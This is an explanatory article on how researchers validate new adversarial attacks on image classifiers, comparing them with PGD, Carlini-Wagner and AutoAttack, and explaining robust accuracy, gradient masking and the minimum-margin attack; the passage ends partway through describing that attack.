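# Validating a new adversarial attack against PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack, on in-distribution and shifted data

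## What an adversarial attack measures and why a weak one misleads

An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Researchers use attacks on image classifiers mainly to measure robustness, by attacking every image in a test set and counting how many the model still gets right. A weak attack misses errors that a stronger one would find, so the model looks more robust than it is. Anyone who proposes a new attack, or replaces an established attack with one that needs less compute, therefore has to validate it by showing that it finds at least as many errors as established attacks do.

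### Classifiers, perturbations and robust accuracy

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest logit. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset for this research, contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, dog and airplane. A CIFAR-10 classifier therefore takes in 3,072 numbers per image and returns ten logits.

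An adversarial example is an altered image that stays close to the original and that the model gets wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write this as three conditions. Take an image x that the classifier g correctly assigns to class c. An altered image z is an adversarial example if

$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z) \le \epsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d.$$

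In words, the model must misclassify z, z must lie within distance epsilon of x, and z must still be an image, with every colour value between 0 and 1.

The distance d is usually one of two norms. The l-infinity norm of a change is the largest amount by which any single colour value moves. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Epsilon, the perturbation size, is the maximum allowed value of the chosen norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the field's public leaderboard, sets epsilon at 8/255 for l-infinity on CIFAR-10, 4/255 for l-infinity on the larger ImageNet dataset, and 0.5 for l2 on CIFAR-10. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 lets an attack move every value by up to eight steps in either direction. An l2 limit of 0.5 allows a change of only about 2.3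 steps per value if the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, but it also lets an attack shift a single value by half its range if the others stay fixed.

These limits are small enough that the true class of the image should not change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that an attack with an l-infinity size of 0.5 could turn any image plain grey, and no classifier could then do better than guess. They concede that norm limits poorly match what real attackers do, but defend using them because the limits are precise and a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

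Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. Researchers want to know the true robust accuracy, which is the share that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of realistic size. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so there is no known efficient general method for solving it.

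The main way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, which puts an attack inside the training loop:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta, y; \theta) \right]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, y is the correct class, and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. At each training step, an attack looks for the change δ that raises the loss most, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to classify the altered image correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the results for every adversarially trained model on RobustBench. The 98 CIFAR-10 models in the l-infinity track average 87.49% accuracy on unaltered images and 53.44% robust accuracy. The most robust model reaches 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, 30 models average 73.12% and 46.69% on the same two measures.

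### Why every attack gives an upper bound

If an attack alters an image within the perturbation limit and the model misclassifies the result, the model is not robust on that image, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on the altered image. A failed attack is inconclusive, because there may be no adversarial example within the limit, or the attack may have missed one that exists.

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because a defender has to show that no attack works. A failed search is weak evidence of this. In their example, a system errs once in a billion random trials, so a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. An attack searches much better than chance does, but when it fails, an adversarial example may still exist.

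It follows that robust accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. If several attacks give different figures for one model, the lowest is the closest to the truth. Ten images and two attacks are enough to see it (✓ marks a correct answer, ✗ an error):

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 90% |
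| Attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 50% |
| Attack B | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 60% |
| A and B pooled | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 40% |

Attack A is the stronger of the two on this model. Averaging the two results to 55% would be a mistake, because B's 60% is only a looser upper bound and is not evidence against A's 50%. B is still useful because it fools image 5, which A missed. Counting every image that either attack fools lowers the bound to 40%, so the model's true robust accuracy is 40% or less. No attack can establish how much less. Certified methods prove, for particular images, that no permitted change can fool the model. This gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, but often one so far below the true value that RobustBench leaves it out.

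RobustBench applies the lowest-figure rule. It lists each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks commonly used as the reference, next to the lowest figure from any evaluation. An early leader on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% in its developers' own evaluation, which added another attack. The leaderboard records this difference, though it amounts to only two of the 10,000 test images.

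A low robust accuracy counts only if the altered images stay within the limit and fool the model as it would actually run. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) had to correct the first version of their report, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, because some of their images broke the limit. Their program ran the attack in several stages and measured epsilon from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the changes grew to ten times the permitted size. For the corrected version, they saved the final images to disk and used a separate script to evaluate them against the original data. Researchers could check any new attack this way with little effort.

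### How weak attacks misled the field

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each colour value changes. The attack changes the image in small steps that raise the loss. In some models, gradient masking makes the gradient useless to an attack even though adversarial examples exist nearby. An attack that searches differently can still find them.

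Ordinary computer arithmetic can cause gradient masking. The gradient of cross-entropy, the usual training loss, shrinks towards zero as the probability the model assigns to the correct class approaches 1. Multiplying all the logits by a thousand leaves every predicted class unchanged, but the probability may then round to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD (projected gradient descent, the most popular gradient attack) made no progress. Dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of the defence's robustness. Masking can also occur in networks with no deliberate defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes zero gradients in two networks trained on voting data and traces the problem to floating-point rounding.

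The best-known study of masked gradients is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). It re-examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but none came with a formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

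Two of those cases show how large the error could be. PixelDefend, which cleans each image with a generative model before classifying it, had a reported robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10, which fell to 9% under a stronger attack. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a string of zeros and ones, had a reported robust accuracy of 80% when combined with adversarial training, and this fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding reaches roughly 50% at the same epsilon, so the weak attack had made a harmful addition look like a gain of about 30 points.

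The two defences that survived both used adversarial training, and the pattern has largely held since. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) documents stronger attacks on thirteen more defences, and a review in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that all thirteen could be broken. The review also finds that adversarial training remains robust in practice, though it scales poorly with model size and does not carry over to other kinds of attack.

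The defence that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 is more troubling for anyone validating an attack, because AutoAttack, the reference, was itself weak against it. The defence adds random noise to several resized copies of an image and combines the predictions of different layers by an unusual voting rule. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8%. Plain PGD with 500 steps lowered this further, to 54.0%. The researchers then replaced the voting rule with a simple average while building their adversarial examples, averaged the gradient over many random draws, and tuned the attack further. Robust accuracy dropped to 11.3%. The sample was only 100 images, but a fall of 50 points is far outside sampling error. A new attack that matched AutoAttack's result on this model would have passed validation while overestimating robust accuracy by about 50 points.

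RobustBench tries to avoid such cases by excluding models that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation loop when they classify. Agreement with a reference attack is most informative on types of model for which there is independent reason to trust that attack.

### Data and attacks that differ from training

The figures so far come from in-distribution data, which are test images from the same source as the training images, such as CIFAR-10's own test set for a model trained on CIFAR-10. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of robustness under changed conditions, distinguishes two kinds of shift from that setting. In a dataset shift, the test images have the same classes but different characteristics, as in ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of objects from ImageNet. In a threat shift, the images stay the same but the attack differs from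 the one used in training, as when a model trained on l-infinity changes of size 8/255 is tested on changes of size 12/255.

On CIFAR-10 models trained for the l-infinity limit, robust accuracy falls by 18 points on average under either shift. This drop measures a change in the models' robustness only if the attack worked equally well on the original and shifted images. If it missed more errors on the shifted images, the real drop is larger than the measured one.

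### Three claims a new attack can make

Carlini and colleagues warn that it is easy to design an attack that never works on any model, and they advise testing a new attack on models that are known to be insecure or were deliberately made insecure. This test catches a useless attack but does not establish how the attack compares with a good one. The further evidence needed depends on what the attack's developers claim.

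Researchers may claim that a new attack is stronger than the reference attack. A valid result with lower robust accuracy proves this for one model, but a general claim requires such results across many models. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, or all but one with a version that needs slightly more computation. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models. Greater strength is the easiest of the claims to check because each successful adversarial example proves that the model is not robust on that input.

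A more modest claim is that the attack is as strong as the reference and takes less compute. Li and colleagues rely on this claim for MM5, which they adopted because their benchmark tests each model 80 times. They describe it as about 32 times faster than AutoAttack, with similar results. The relevant measure is the gap, which is robust accuracy under the new attack minus robust accuracy under the reference, in percentage points. A positive gap means that the new attack is weaker. The gap has to be close to zero on each model, not just on average, because averaging over a hundred models can hide one that is badly overrated. The saving in compute has to be measured separately.

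Some methods are meant only to rank models. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) screens models with a score that requires no attack and is about 30 times faster to compute than PGD. Its rankings agree with AutoAttack's at a Kendall's tau of at least 0.81. Kendall's tau is the number of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, so 0.81 means that roughly nine pairs in ten match. The score may be good enough to weed out poor candidates, though Talluri notes that it was validated only on convolutional networks, an older family of image models.

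A good ranking does not show that the robust accuracy figures are correct, since an attack that overstated every figure by exactly ten points would still rank the models perfectly. Small errors can also produce a wrong ranking. The top two models on an early RobustBench list had robust accuracies of 66.58% and 65.88%, so an attack that overstated only the second figure by one point would have swapped them.

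## The baselines: PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack

Papers that propose a new attack usually compare it with PGD, an attack labelled CW after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, and AutoAttack. These baselines overlap, since most CW results come from PGD with a different loss, and two of AutoAttack's four component attacks are PGD with an adaptive step size. The same label can also cover different losses, step counts and numbers of restarts, which can change robust accuracy by several points, so readers need to know what was run under each name.

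### PGD

The simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient once and moves every colour value by epsilon in the direction that raises the loss. PGD takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to train robust models and to test them. For the l-infinity norm, each step is

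$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\left( x^{(t)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x^{(t)}, y)\big) \right).$$

Here xᵗ is the altered image after t steps, α is the step size, and ℓ is the loss, normally cross-entropy. The projection Π moves any colour value that is more than ε from the original back to that limit, and keeps every value between 0 and 1.

For example, in an image with two pixels of brightness 0.50 and 0.20, an epsilon of 0.10 lets the first pixel range from 0.40 to 0.60 and the second from 0.10 to 0.30. Suppose the attack starts at a random point in this range, 0.58 and 0.17, where the gradient is 0.002 for the first pixel and −1 for the second. The step uses only the signs of the gradient, so a step size of 0.04 raises the first pixel to 0.62 and lowers the second to 0.13. The first pixel is now above its limit, so the projection returns it to 0.60. The next step starts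 from 0.60 and 0.13 with a new gradient.

Before the projection, both pixels moved by 0.04, although one gradient was 500 times smaller than the other. The sign step ignores the size of the gradient, so a pixel stays still only if its gradient is exactly zero. This suits the l-infinity norm, which allows each value to change by up to epsilon regardless of how much the others change. For the l2 norm, PGD instead scales the whole gradient to length 1, and the projection shrinks the total change if it is longer than epsilon.

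The random start adds uniform noise between −epsilon and epsilon to each value before the first step. *Torchattacks* (2020), a library of attacks for PyTorch, makes the random start optional, so two results labelled PGD may differ in whether they used one. A restart repeats the attack from a new random point, and the image counts as an error if any run fools the model. A label such as PGD-20 gives the number of steps but not the step size, the number of restarts or the loss.

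Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on individual images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The runs on each image ended at altered versions that were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. From this, they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, so a model that withstood PGD would withstand all such attacks.

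The conjecture held up fairly well for their own training method. AutoAttack later lowered the reported robust accuracy of their public CIFAR-10 model from 47.04% to 44.04%. But the conjecture was badly wrong for many other defences. The experiment compared only cross-entropy losses, so similar values from every start are no evidence against a different loss finding more errors.

### The original Carlini-Wagner attack

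Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, asked a different question from PGD's. PGD fixes the size of the change and looks for an error within it. Their attack, which later papers usually cite by its 2017 conference date, looks for the smallest change that produces an error. It is a targeted attack, meaning that it pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class t. The l2 version solves

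$$\min_w \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \, f(x'), \qquad x' = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w) + 1\big),$$

$$f(x') = \max\Big( \max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'), \; -\kappa \Big),$$

where z stands for the logits. The first term keeps the altered image close to the original. The function f is positive as long as some other class has a higher logit than the target, so lowering it pushes the model towards the target class. The constant κ sets how decisively the target has to win, and Carlini and Wagner left it at 0. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the altered image automatically has valid colour values and needs no projection.

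The constant c balances the two terms. If it is too small, the optimiser stays near the original image and never changes the class. If it is too large, the optimiser changes the image more than necessary to reach the target class. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore used binary search to find the smallest value that worked. They tried 20 values and ran 10,000 optimisation steps for each, or 200,000 steps for one image and one target class. For each value, the optimiser usually came close to its final result within the first 1,000 steps.

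On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the attack succeeded on every image. With the easiest target class for each image, the average l2 change was 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, an earlier attack that also looks for small changes. As in the previous section's definition, robust accuracy is the share of images whose smallest successful change is larger than epsilon, so one run of such an attack gives the figure for every epsilon.

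Carlini and Wagner also built an l-infinity version of their attack. Minimising the l-infinity norm directly works poorly, because its gradient affects only the largest change and the optimiser alternates between pixels. They instead penalised every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by 10% each time all the changes were below it.

### What CW means in most result tables

Most tables that list CW next to PGD at a fixed epsilon report neither of these attacks. They report PGD with the cross-entropy loss replaced by a margin loss derived from Carlini and Wagner's f:

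$$\mathrm{CW}(x, y) = \max_{i \neq y} z_i(x) - z_y(x).$$

The margin loss is the highest wrong logit minus the true class's logit, so it is positive exactly when the model errs. It has no distance term, no constant c and no binary search, and it accepts any wrong class. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the label "CW" for an attack with this loss. Its comparison of losses runs PGD and CW for 20 steps each at the same epsilon. The margin loss raised the attack success rate from 48.27% to 49.13% on CIFAR-10, and from 41.89% to 45.08% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

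CW (fixed size) is a clearer name for this attack. Beating its search of perhaps 20 steps is little evidence that a new attack would beat the original search of up to 200,000. The opposite mistake is to run the original l2 attack and then score its images against an l-infinity limit. An l2 change of 0.3 can move a single colour value by 0.3, almost ten times the usual limit of 8/255. Images over the limit would count as failures even though the attack was minimising the l2 change, and the new attack would look stronger than it is.

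### Why cross-entropy gradients vanish

The margin loss has an advantage over cross-entropy when a model is very confident. If p is the probability the model gives to each class, the gradient of cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big).$$

Each wrong logit's weight is its class's probability, and the true logit's weight is the true class's probability minus 1. These weights shrink together as the model grows more confident, which causes the fading gradients described in the previous section. The margin loss instead gives the true logit a weight of −1 and the highest wrong logit a weight of +1, whatever the probabilities are.

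Suppose a ten-class model gives the nine wrong classes equal logits. The weights then depend only on how far the true logit leads. The figures below assume 32-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for these models:

| Lead of the true logit | Probability of the true class | Cross-entropy: weight of the true logit | Cross-entropy: weight of each wrong logit | Margin loss: the two weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
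| 2 | 0.45 | −0.55 | 0.061 | −1 and +1 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | −0.0004 | 0.00005 | −1 and +1 |
| 20 | rounds to 1 | 0 | 0.000000002 | −1 and +1 |
| 110 | rounds to 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 and +1 |

At a lead of 10, the weight on the true logit is about 2,400 times smaller under cross-entropy than under the margin loss. This does little harm by itself to PGD with a sign step, since the step ignores the gradient's size. At a lead of 20, the weight on the true logit has rounded to zero, and the attack can only push the wrong logits up. At 110, the weights on the wrong logits have also rounded to zero, so the sign of every gradient entry is zero and PGD stays at its starting point. Some entries may reach zero earlier, because backpropagating to the pixels multiplies these weights by other small numbers.

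Cross-entropy causes problems sooner in an attack that weighs the loss against distance. Carlini and Wagner found that its gradient averaged about 2^−20 near the original image and 2^−1 at the closest adversarial example, roughly a 500,000-fold rise. If the constant c, which weights the loss, is large enough to move the optimiser away from the original image, it is far too large near an adversarial example. Of the seven objectives they tried, those based on differences of logits were among the best.

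Their main case was defensive distillation, a defence that produces very large logits. It trains a network with the logits divided by a "temperature", for example 100, and removes the division when the network is in use. The network learns to compensate for the division, so its logits grow about a hundredfold. Carlini and Wagner measured the average total size of the logits as 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it. With distillation, the gradient rounded to zero in most cases. The defence had reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image, with somewhat larger l2 changes than on the undefended network.

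Shrinking the logits is an alternative to changing the loss. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified a standard attack by shrinking the logits and making two other minor changes. The modified attack caused 96.4% of MNIST images to be classified as the chosen wrong class.

### Auto-PGD and the DLR loss

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to deal with two weaknesses of PGD, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Their replacement for PGD, Auto-PGD (APGD), requires the user to choose only the number of steps. It begins with a step size of twice epsilon, enough to cross the whole permitted range in one step, and adds momentum, so each step keeps part of the previous one. At fixed checkpoints, it either halves the step size or leaves it unchanged.

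With 100 steps, the checkpoints fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if it did not do so at the previous checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it returns to the best image so far and searches more finely around it. The long first interval lets the attack explore before it concentrates on one region.

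The schedule scales with the total number of steps, so a 40-step run differs from the first 40 steps of a 100-step run. The first checkpoint in a 40-step run comes after step 9. Croce and Hein observed that runs with more steps raised the loss more slowly at first but eventually reached higher values. Standard PGD with a fixed step size soon stopped improving, and giving it more steps helped little.

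They compared the two on 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness, each with 100 steps and five restarts. These are the average robust accuracies, where lower means a stronger attack:

| | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, best fixed step size | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Replacing cross-entropy with another loss lowered the average by about four to five points, while switching to Auto-PGD lowered it by one or two. Fixed steps did better mainly on models with masked gradients, where a large step of twice epsilon makes PGD behave almost like a random search.

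DLR, the difference of logits ratio, is a margin loss divided by another difference of logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\mathrm{CW}(x,y)}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

The numerator is the margin loss given above, and the subscripts (1) and (3) mark the largest and third-largest logits. If the true class has a logit of 6 and the next two have 4 and 1, the margin loss is −2 and DLR is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 changes the margin loss to −2,000 but leaves DLR at −0.4. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither loss. A defence therefore cannot weaken DLR just by inflating its logits, though extreme rescaling could in principle still weaken the plain margin loss. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because with the second-largest the ratio would be −1 for every correctly classified image, and its gradient would be zero.

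A targeted version replaces the highest wrong logit by that of a chosen class t:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}.$$

Averaging the third and fourth logits avoids the same problem when t is the third-ranked class. The formula needs at least four classes.

On average, DLR is only slightly better than the margin loss, and with fixed-step PGD it is no better. Its benefit is in the worst cases, since on individual models the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

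### FAB, Square and the sequential run

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD first on cross-entropy and then on targeted DLR, followed by two attacks of a different kind. The first, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), looks for the smallest change that causes an error, as the original Carlini-Wagner attack does, but its method is more geometric. It approximates the boundary between two classes by a flat surface, moves to the nearest point on that surface, and repeats from there while staying close to the original image. The targeted version uses only the boundary with one chosen class at a time, so the computation it needs does not grow with the number of classes.

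Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes the colours of a randomly placed square, checks the model's scores, and keeps the change if it helps. The squares get smaller as the attack goes on. AutoAttack gives it 5,000 tries per image. Each gradient-based run has 100 steps. The targeted attacks run once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes per image, so the attacks target all of them.

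AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence. As Croce and colleagues describe it for RobustBench, each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones. This saves computation and gives the same robust accuracy as running all four on every image and counting an image as misclassified if any attack succeeds.

Results for four CIFAR-10 models from Croce and Hein's test show how much the mixture can matter. The second model comes from work on controlling a network's level sets and is the one whose gradients were almost all zero. The third, a k-winners-take-all network, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, which makes its scores jump abruptly as the image changes. The fourth replaces the usual training loss. All the figures are robust accuracies, from each attack run alone and from the ensemble:

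| Model | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Level-set training | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Replaced training loss | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

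On the adversarially trained model, the results of the three gradient attacks are within half a point of each other, so validating against any one of them would give much the same answer. On each of the other three models, at least one component attack fails almost completely. FAB did not fool the k-winners-take-all network on a single image, while Square, normally the weakest attack on CIFAR-10, was the strongest by 12 points. The last model's true robust accuracy is zero, but it would have been measured as 89.48% using the cross-entropy attack alone.

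### The 2020 test on published models

The large test behind these figures covered 49 models with no random component, 43 trained for l-infinity robustness and 6 for l2. It also covered a smaller group with random components. AutoAttack used the same settings on all 49. Of the 13 reductions of more than 10 points mentioned earlier, 8 exceeded 30 points. The largest was on an MNIST model, where robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. Some of the original papers had used only part of the test set, which may explain small differences but not ones this large.

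AutoAttack failed to lower the reported figure in only one case, where its result was 0.03 points higher. The earlier evaluation had used a variant of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, which takes much more computation than AutoAttack. PGD can therefore match AutoAttack on a suitable model if it is run with enough computation.

Targeted DLR was the strongest component overall. Run alone, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 45 of the 49 models, compared with 39 for FAB, 21 for Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and 17 for Square. It was also the most dependable, staying less than 12 points behind the best component on every model, while cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind, Square up to 70 and FAB up to 59. The order changed on MNIST, where Square gave a lower robust accuracy than reported for all nine models.

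Models with random components needed different settings. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step, used untargeted losses, and left FAB out of most runs because its images lie so close to the class boundary that a little randomness can undo the misclassification. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all nine evaluations, by more than 10 points in seven. The defence that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 shows that AutoAttack, even with these settings, is not guaranteed to be reliable on a new kind of randomised model.

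For one MNIST model, AutoAttack's result can also be checked against a proven lower bound. The model's robust accuracy is proven to be at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so it missed errors on at most 0.64% of the test images. The developers trained this model to make the proof possible. For most models, trust in AutoAttack rests on its record against other attacks.

### Which AutoAttack?

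A reference attack needs to be the same for everyone who compares against it, but the name AutoAttack is used for more than one ensemble. Gao and colleagues use AA for an ensemble with untargeted DLR and untargeted FAB, and T-AA for the one with targeted versions of both. Croce and Hein finally adopted the targeted version, which is called "standard" in the code and used by the RobustBench leaderboard. Gao and colleagues' AA column therefore reports results for a weaker attack than the leaderboard's.

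The documentation makes this mistake easy to make. The code's description, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, lists the parts as APGD-DLR and FAB without mentioning targets. The RobustBench paper describes FAB as targeted but does not describe DLR that way. The code also offers a "plus" version that takes more compute, a "rand" version for models with random components, and a "custom" version that lets the user choose the parts.

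Using targets can make a large difference. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted DLR gave a lower robust accuracy than untargeted DLR on 35 of 36 models, even though the untargeted attack had five restarts. The difference was often one to three points but reached 12.48 on one CIFAR-10 model, where robust accuracy was 48.41% under untargeted DLR and 35.93% under targeted DLR. Other attacks in an ensemble can close part of this gap. Untargeted FAB alone brought that model down to 38.88%, so an untargeted ensemble would have given 38.88% or less. The targeted ensemble gave 34.22%. A new attack could therefore match the untargeted ensemble and still be more than four points weaker than the targeted one.

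Researchers also trim the ensemble to save time. In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured what each attack contributes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On three robust models without masked gradients, the two Auto-PGD attacks found nearly all the errors, while FAB and Square added at most about 0.2 points and took up most of the computation. On a k-winners-take-all network, however, Square added about 10 points. Leaving Square out is safe only if the model has no masked gradients, which someone testing an unfamiliar defence may not know in advance. FAB can also contribute more on some models. It was the strongest single attack on one 2019 defence in Croce and Hein's test, reducing robust accuracy to 31.19%, compared with 33.61% for targeted DLR and 29.35% for the full ensemble.

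Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, gives a recent example of how much ordinary trimming changes the figures. Wang dropped FAB, cut the number of steps from 100 to 40, and used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Robust accuracies were about 0.5 points higher than on the RobustBench leaderboard, which Wang attributes to borderline images that survive 40 steps but not 100. The smaller test set may also have contributed. For a model with robust accuracy near 70%, the figure from a random quarter of the 10,000 images typically differs from the full-set figure by about 0.8 points, and because Wang used the same sample for every model, their figures would tend to shift in the same direction.

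Wang wanted to compare models, and since they all faced the same attack, half a point of robust accuracy matters little unless the models are very close. When validating a new attack, half a point can reverse the result. Suppose a model's robust accuracy is 60.0% under the full AutoAttack, 60.5% under a trimmed version and 60.4% under the new attack. The gap is +0.4 points against the full version, so the new attack is weaker, but −0.1 against the trimmed version, which makes the new attack seem stronger.

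Researchers can also trim AutoAttack by accident. Torchattacks runs Auto-PGD for 10 steps by default, a tenth of what AutoAttack uses, so anyone who keeps the default gets a much smaller search under the same name. Authors who use AutoAttack as a reference should therefore state the version, whether DLR and FAB were targeted and at how many classes, the number of steps and restarts, any parts they left out, and which test images they attacked.

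## How a new attack claims to improve: the minimum-margin example

Most of AutoAttack's running time goes to images that survive, because each must go through all four component attacks. The minimum-margin (MM) attack, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2022, is meant to achieve the same result with a single gradient attack. It closely resembles AutoAttack's targeted Auto-PGD component, but has a simpler loss and, in its faster versions, fewer target classes and a fifth of the steps. Some of these changes make the attack stronger, while others only reduce computation.

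### A loss for one wrong class at a time

Cross-entropy has another problem besides vanishing gradients. It depends only on the probability of the true class, but the model errs when a wrong class becomes more probable than the true one. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two altered versions of the same image. In the first, the true class has a probability of 30% and the leading wrong class 20%, so the model is still right. In the second, the figures are 35% and 57%, so the model errs. Cross-entropy is 1.20 for the first and 1.06 for the second, so an attack that maximises it would select the first, even though only the second fools the model.

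The margin loss puts these two images in the right order, but its untargeted form can miss an easier target because it always compares the true class with the wrong class that currently has the highest logit. Suppose a model gives a picture of a horse a logit of 5 for horse, 4 for deer and 3 for dog. Within the perturbation limit, an attack can close the gap between horse and deer by at most 0.8, but the gap between horse and dog by 2.5. An untargeted attack starts by pushing towards deer because its logit is higher than dog's. If the gap to dog hardly changes along the way, the attack stays on deer and ends 0.2 short. An attack aimed at dog from the start would succeed.

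The MM attack therefore fixes one wrong class t and maximises the plain difference between two logits:

$$\ell_t(x') = z_t(x') - z_y(x').$$

It then repeats the search for other values of t. In a 20-step comparison on four datasets, this loss raised the attack success rate by 1.8 to 2.5 points over the untargeted margin loss. Part of that gain may come from extra computation, since the MM loss needs a separate run for each target. Gao and colleagues credit the loss to an earlier attack by Gowal and others (2019), and they attribute that attack's weaker results to its fixed step size.

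They also tested whether to rescale the logits, as targeted DLR does. With 20 fixed steps on one CIFAR-10 model, the plain logit difference fooled the model on 5,219 of the 10,000 test images, and targeted DLR fooled it on 5,078. Rescaling therefore weakened the attack on this ordinary adversarially trained model, though it may still help against models with inflated logits.

### Fewer targets, early stopping and adaptive steps

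For each image, the attack works as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean image and rank the wrong classes by their probability.
2. Starting from the clean image, run the gradient search towards the highest-ranked class.
3. If the model now errs, stop. Otherwise, go back to the clean image and try the next class, until the set number of targets is used up.

Ranking the classes takes almost no time, and it lets the attack skip those that are unlikely to work. On CIFAR-10, attacking five targets instead of all nine kept 99.78% of the successes in 56% of the time. On CIFAR-100, where each image has 99 wrong classes, five targets kept 99.82% of the successes in 5% of the time.

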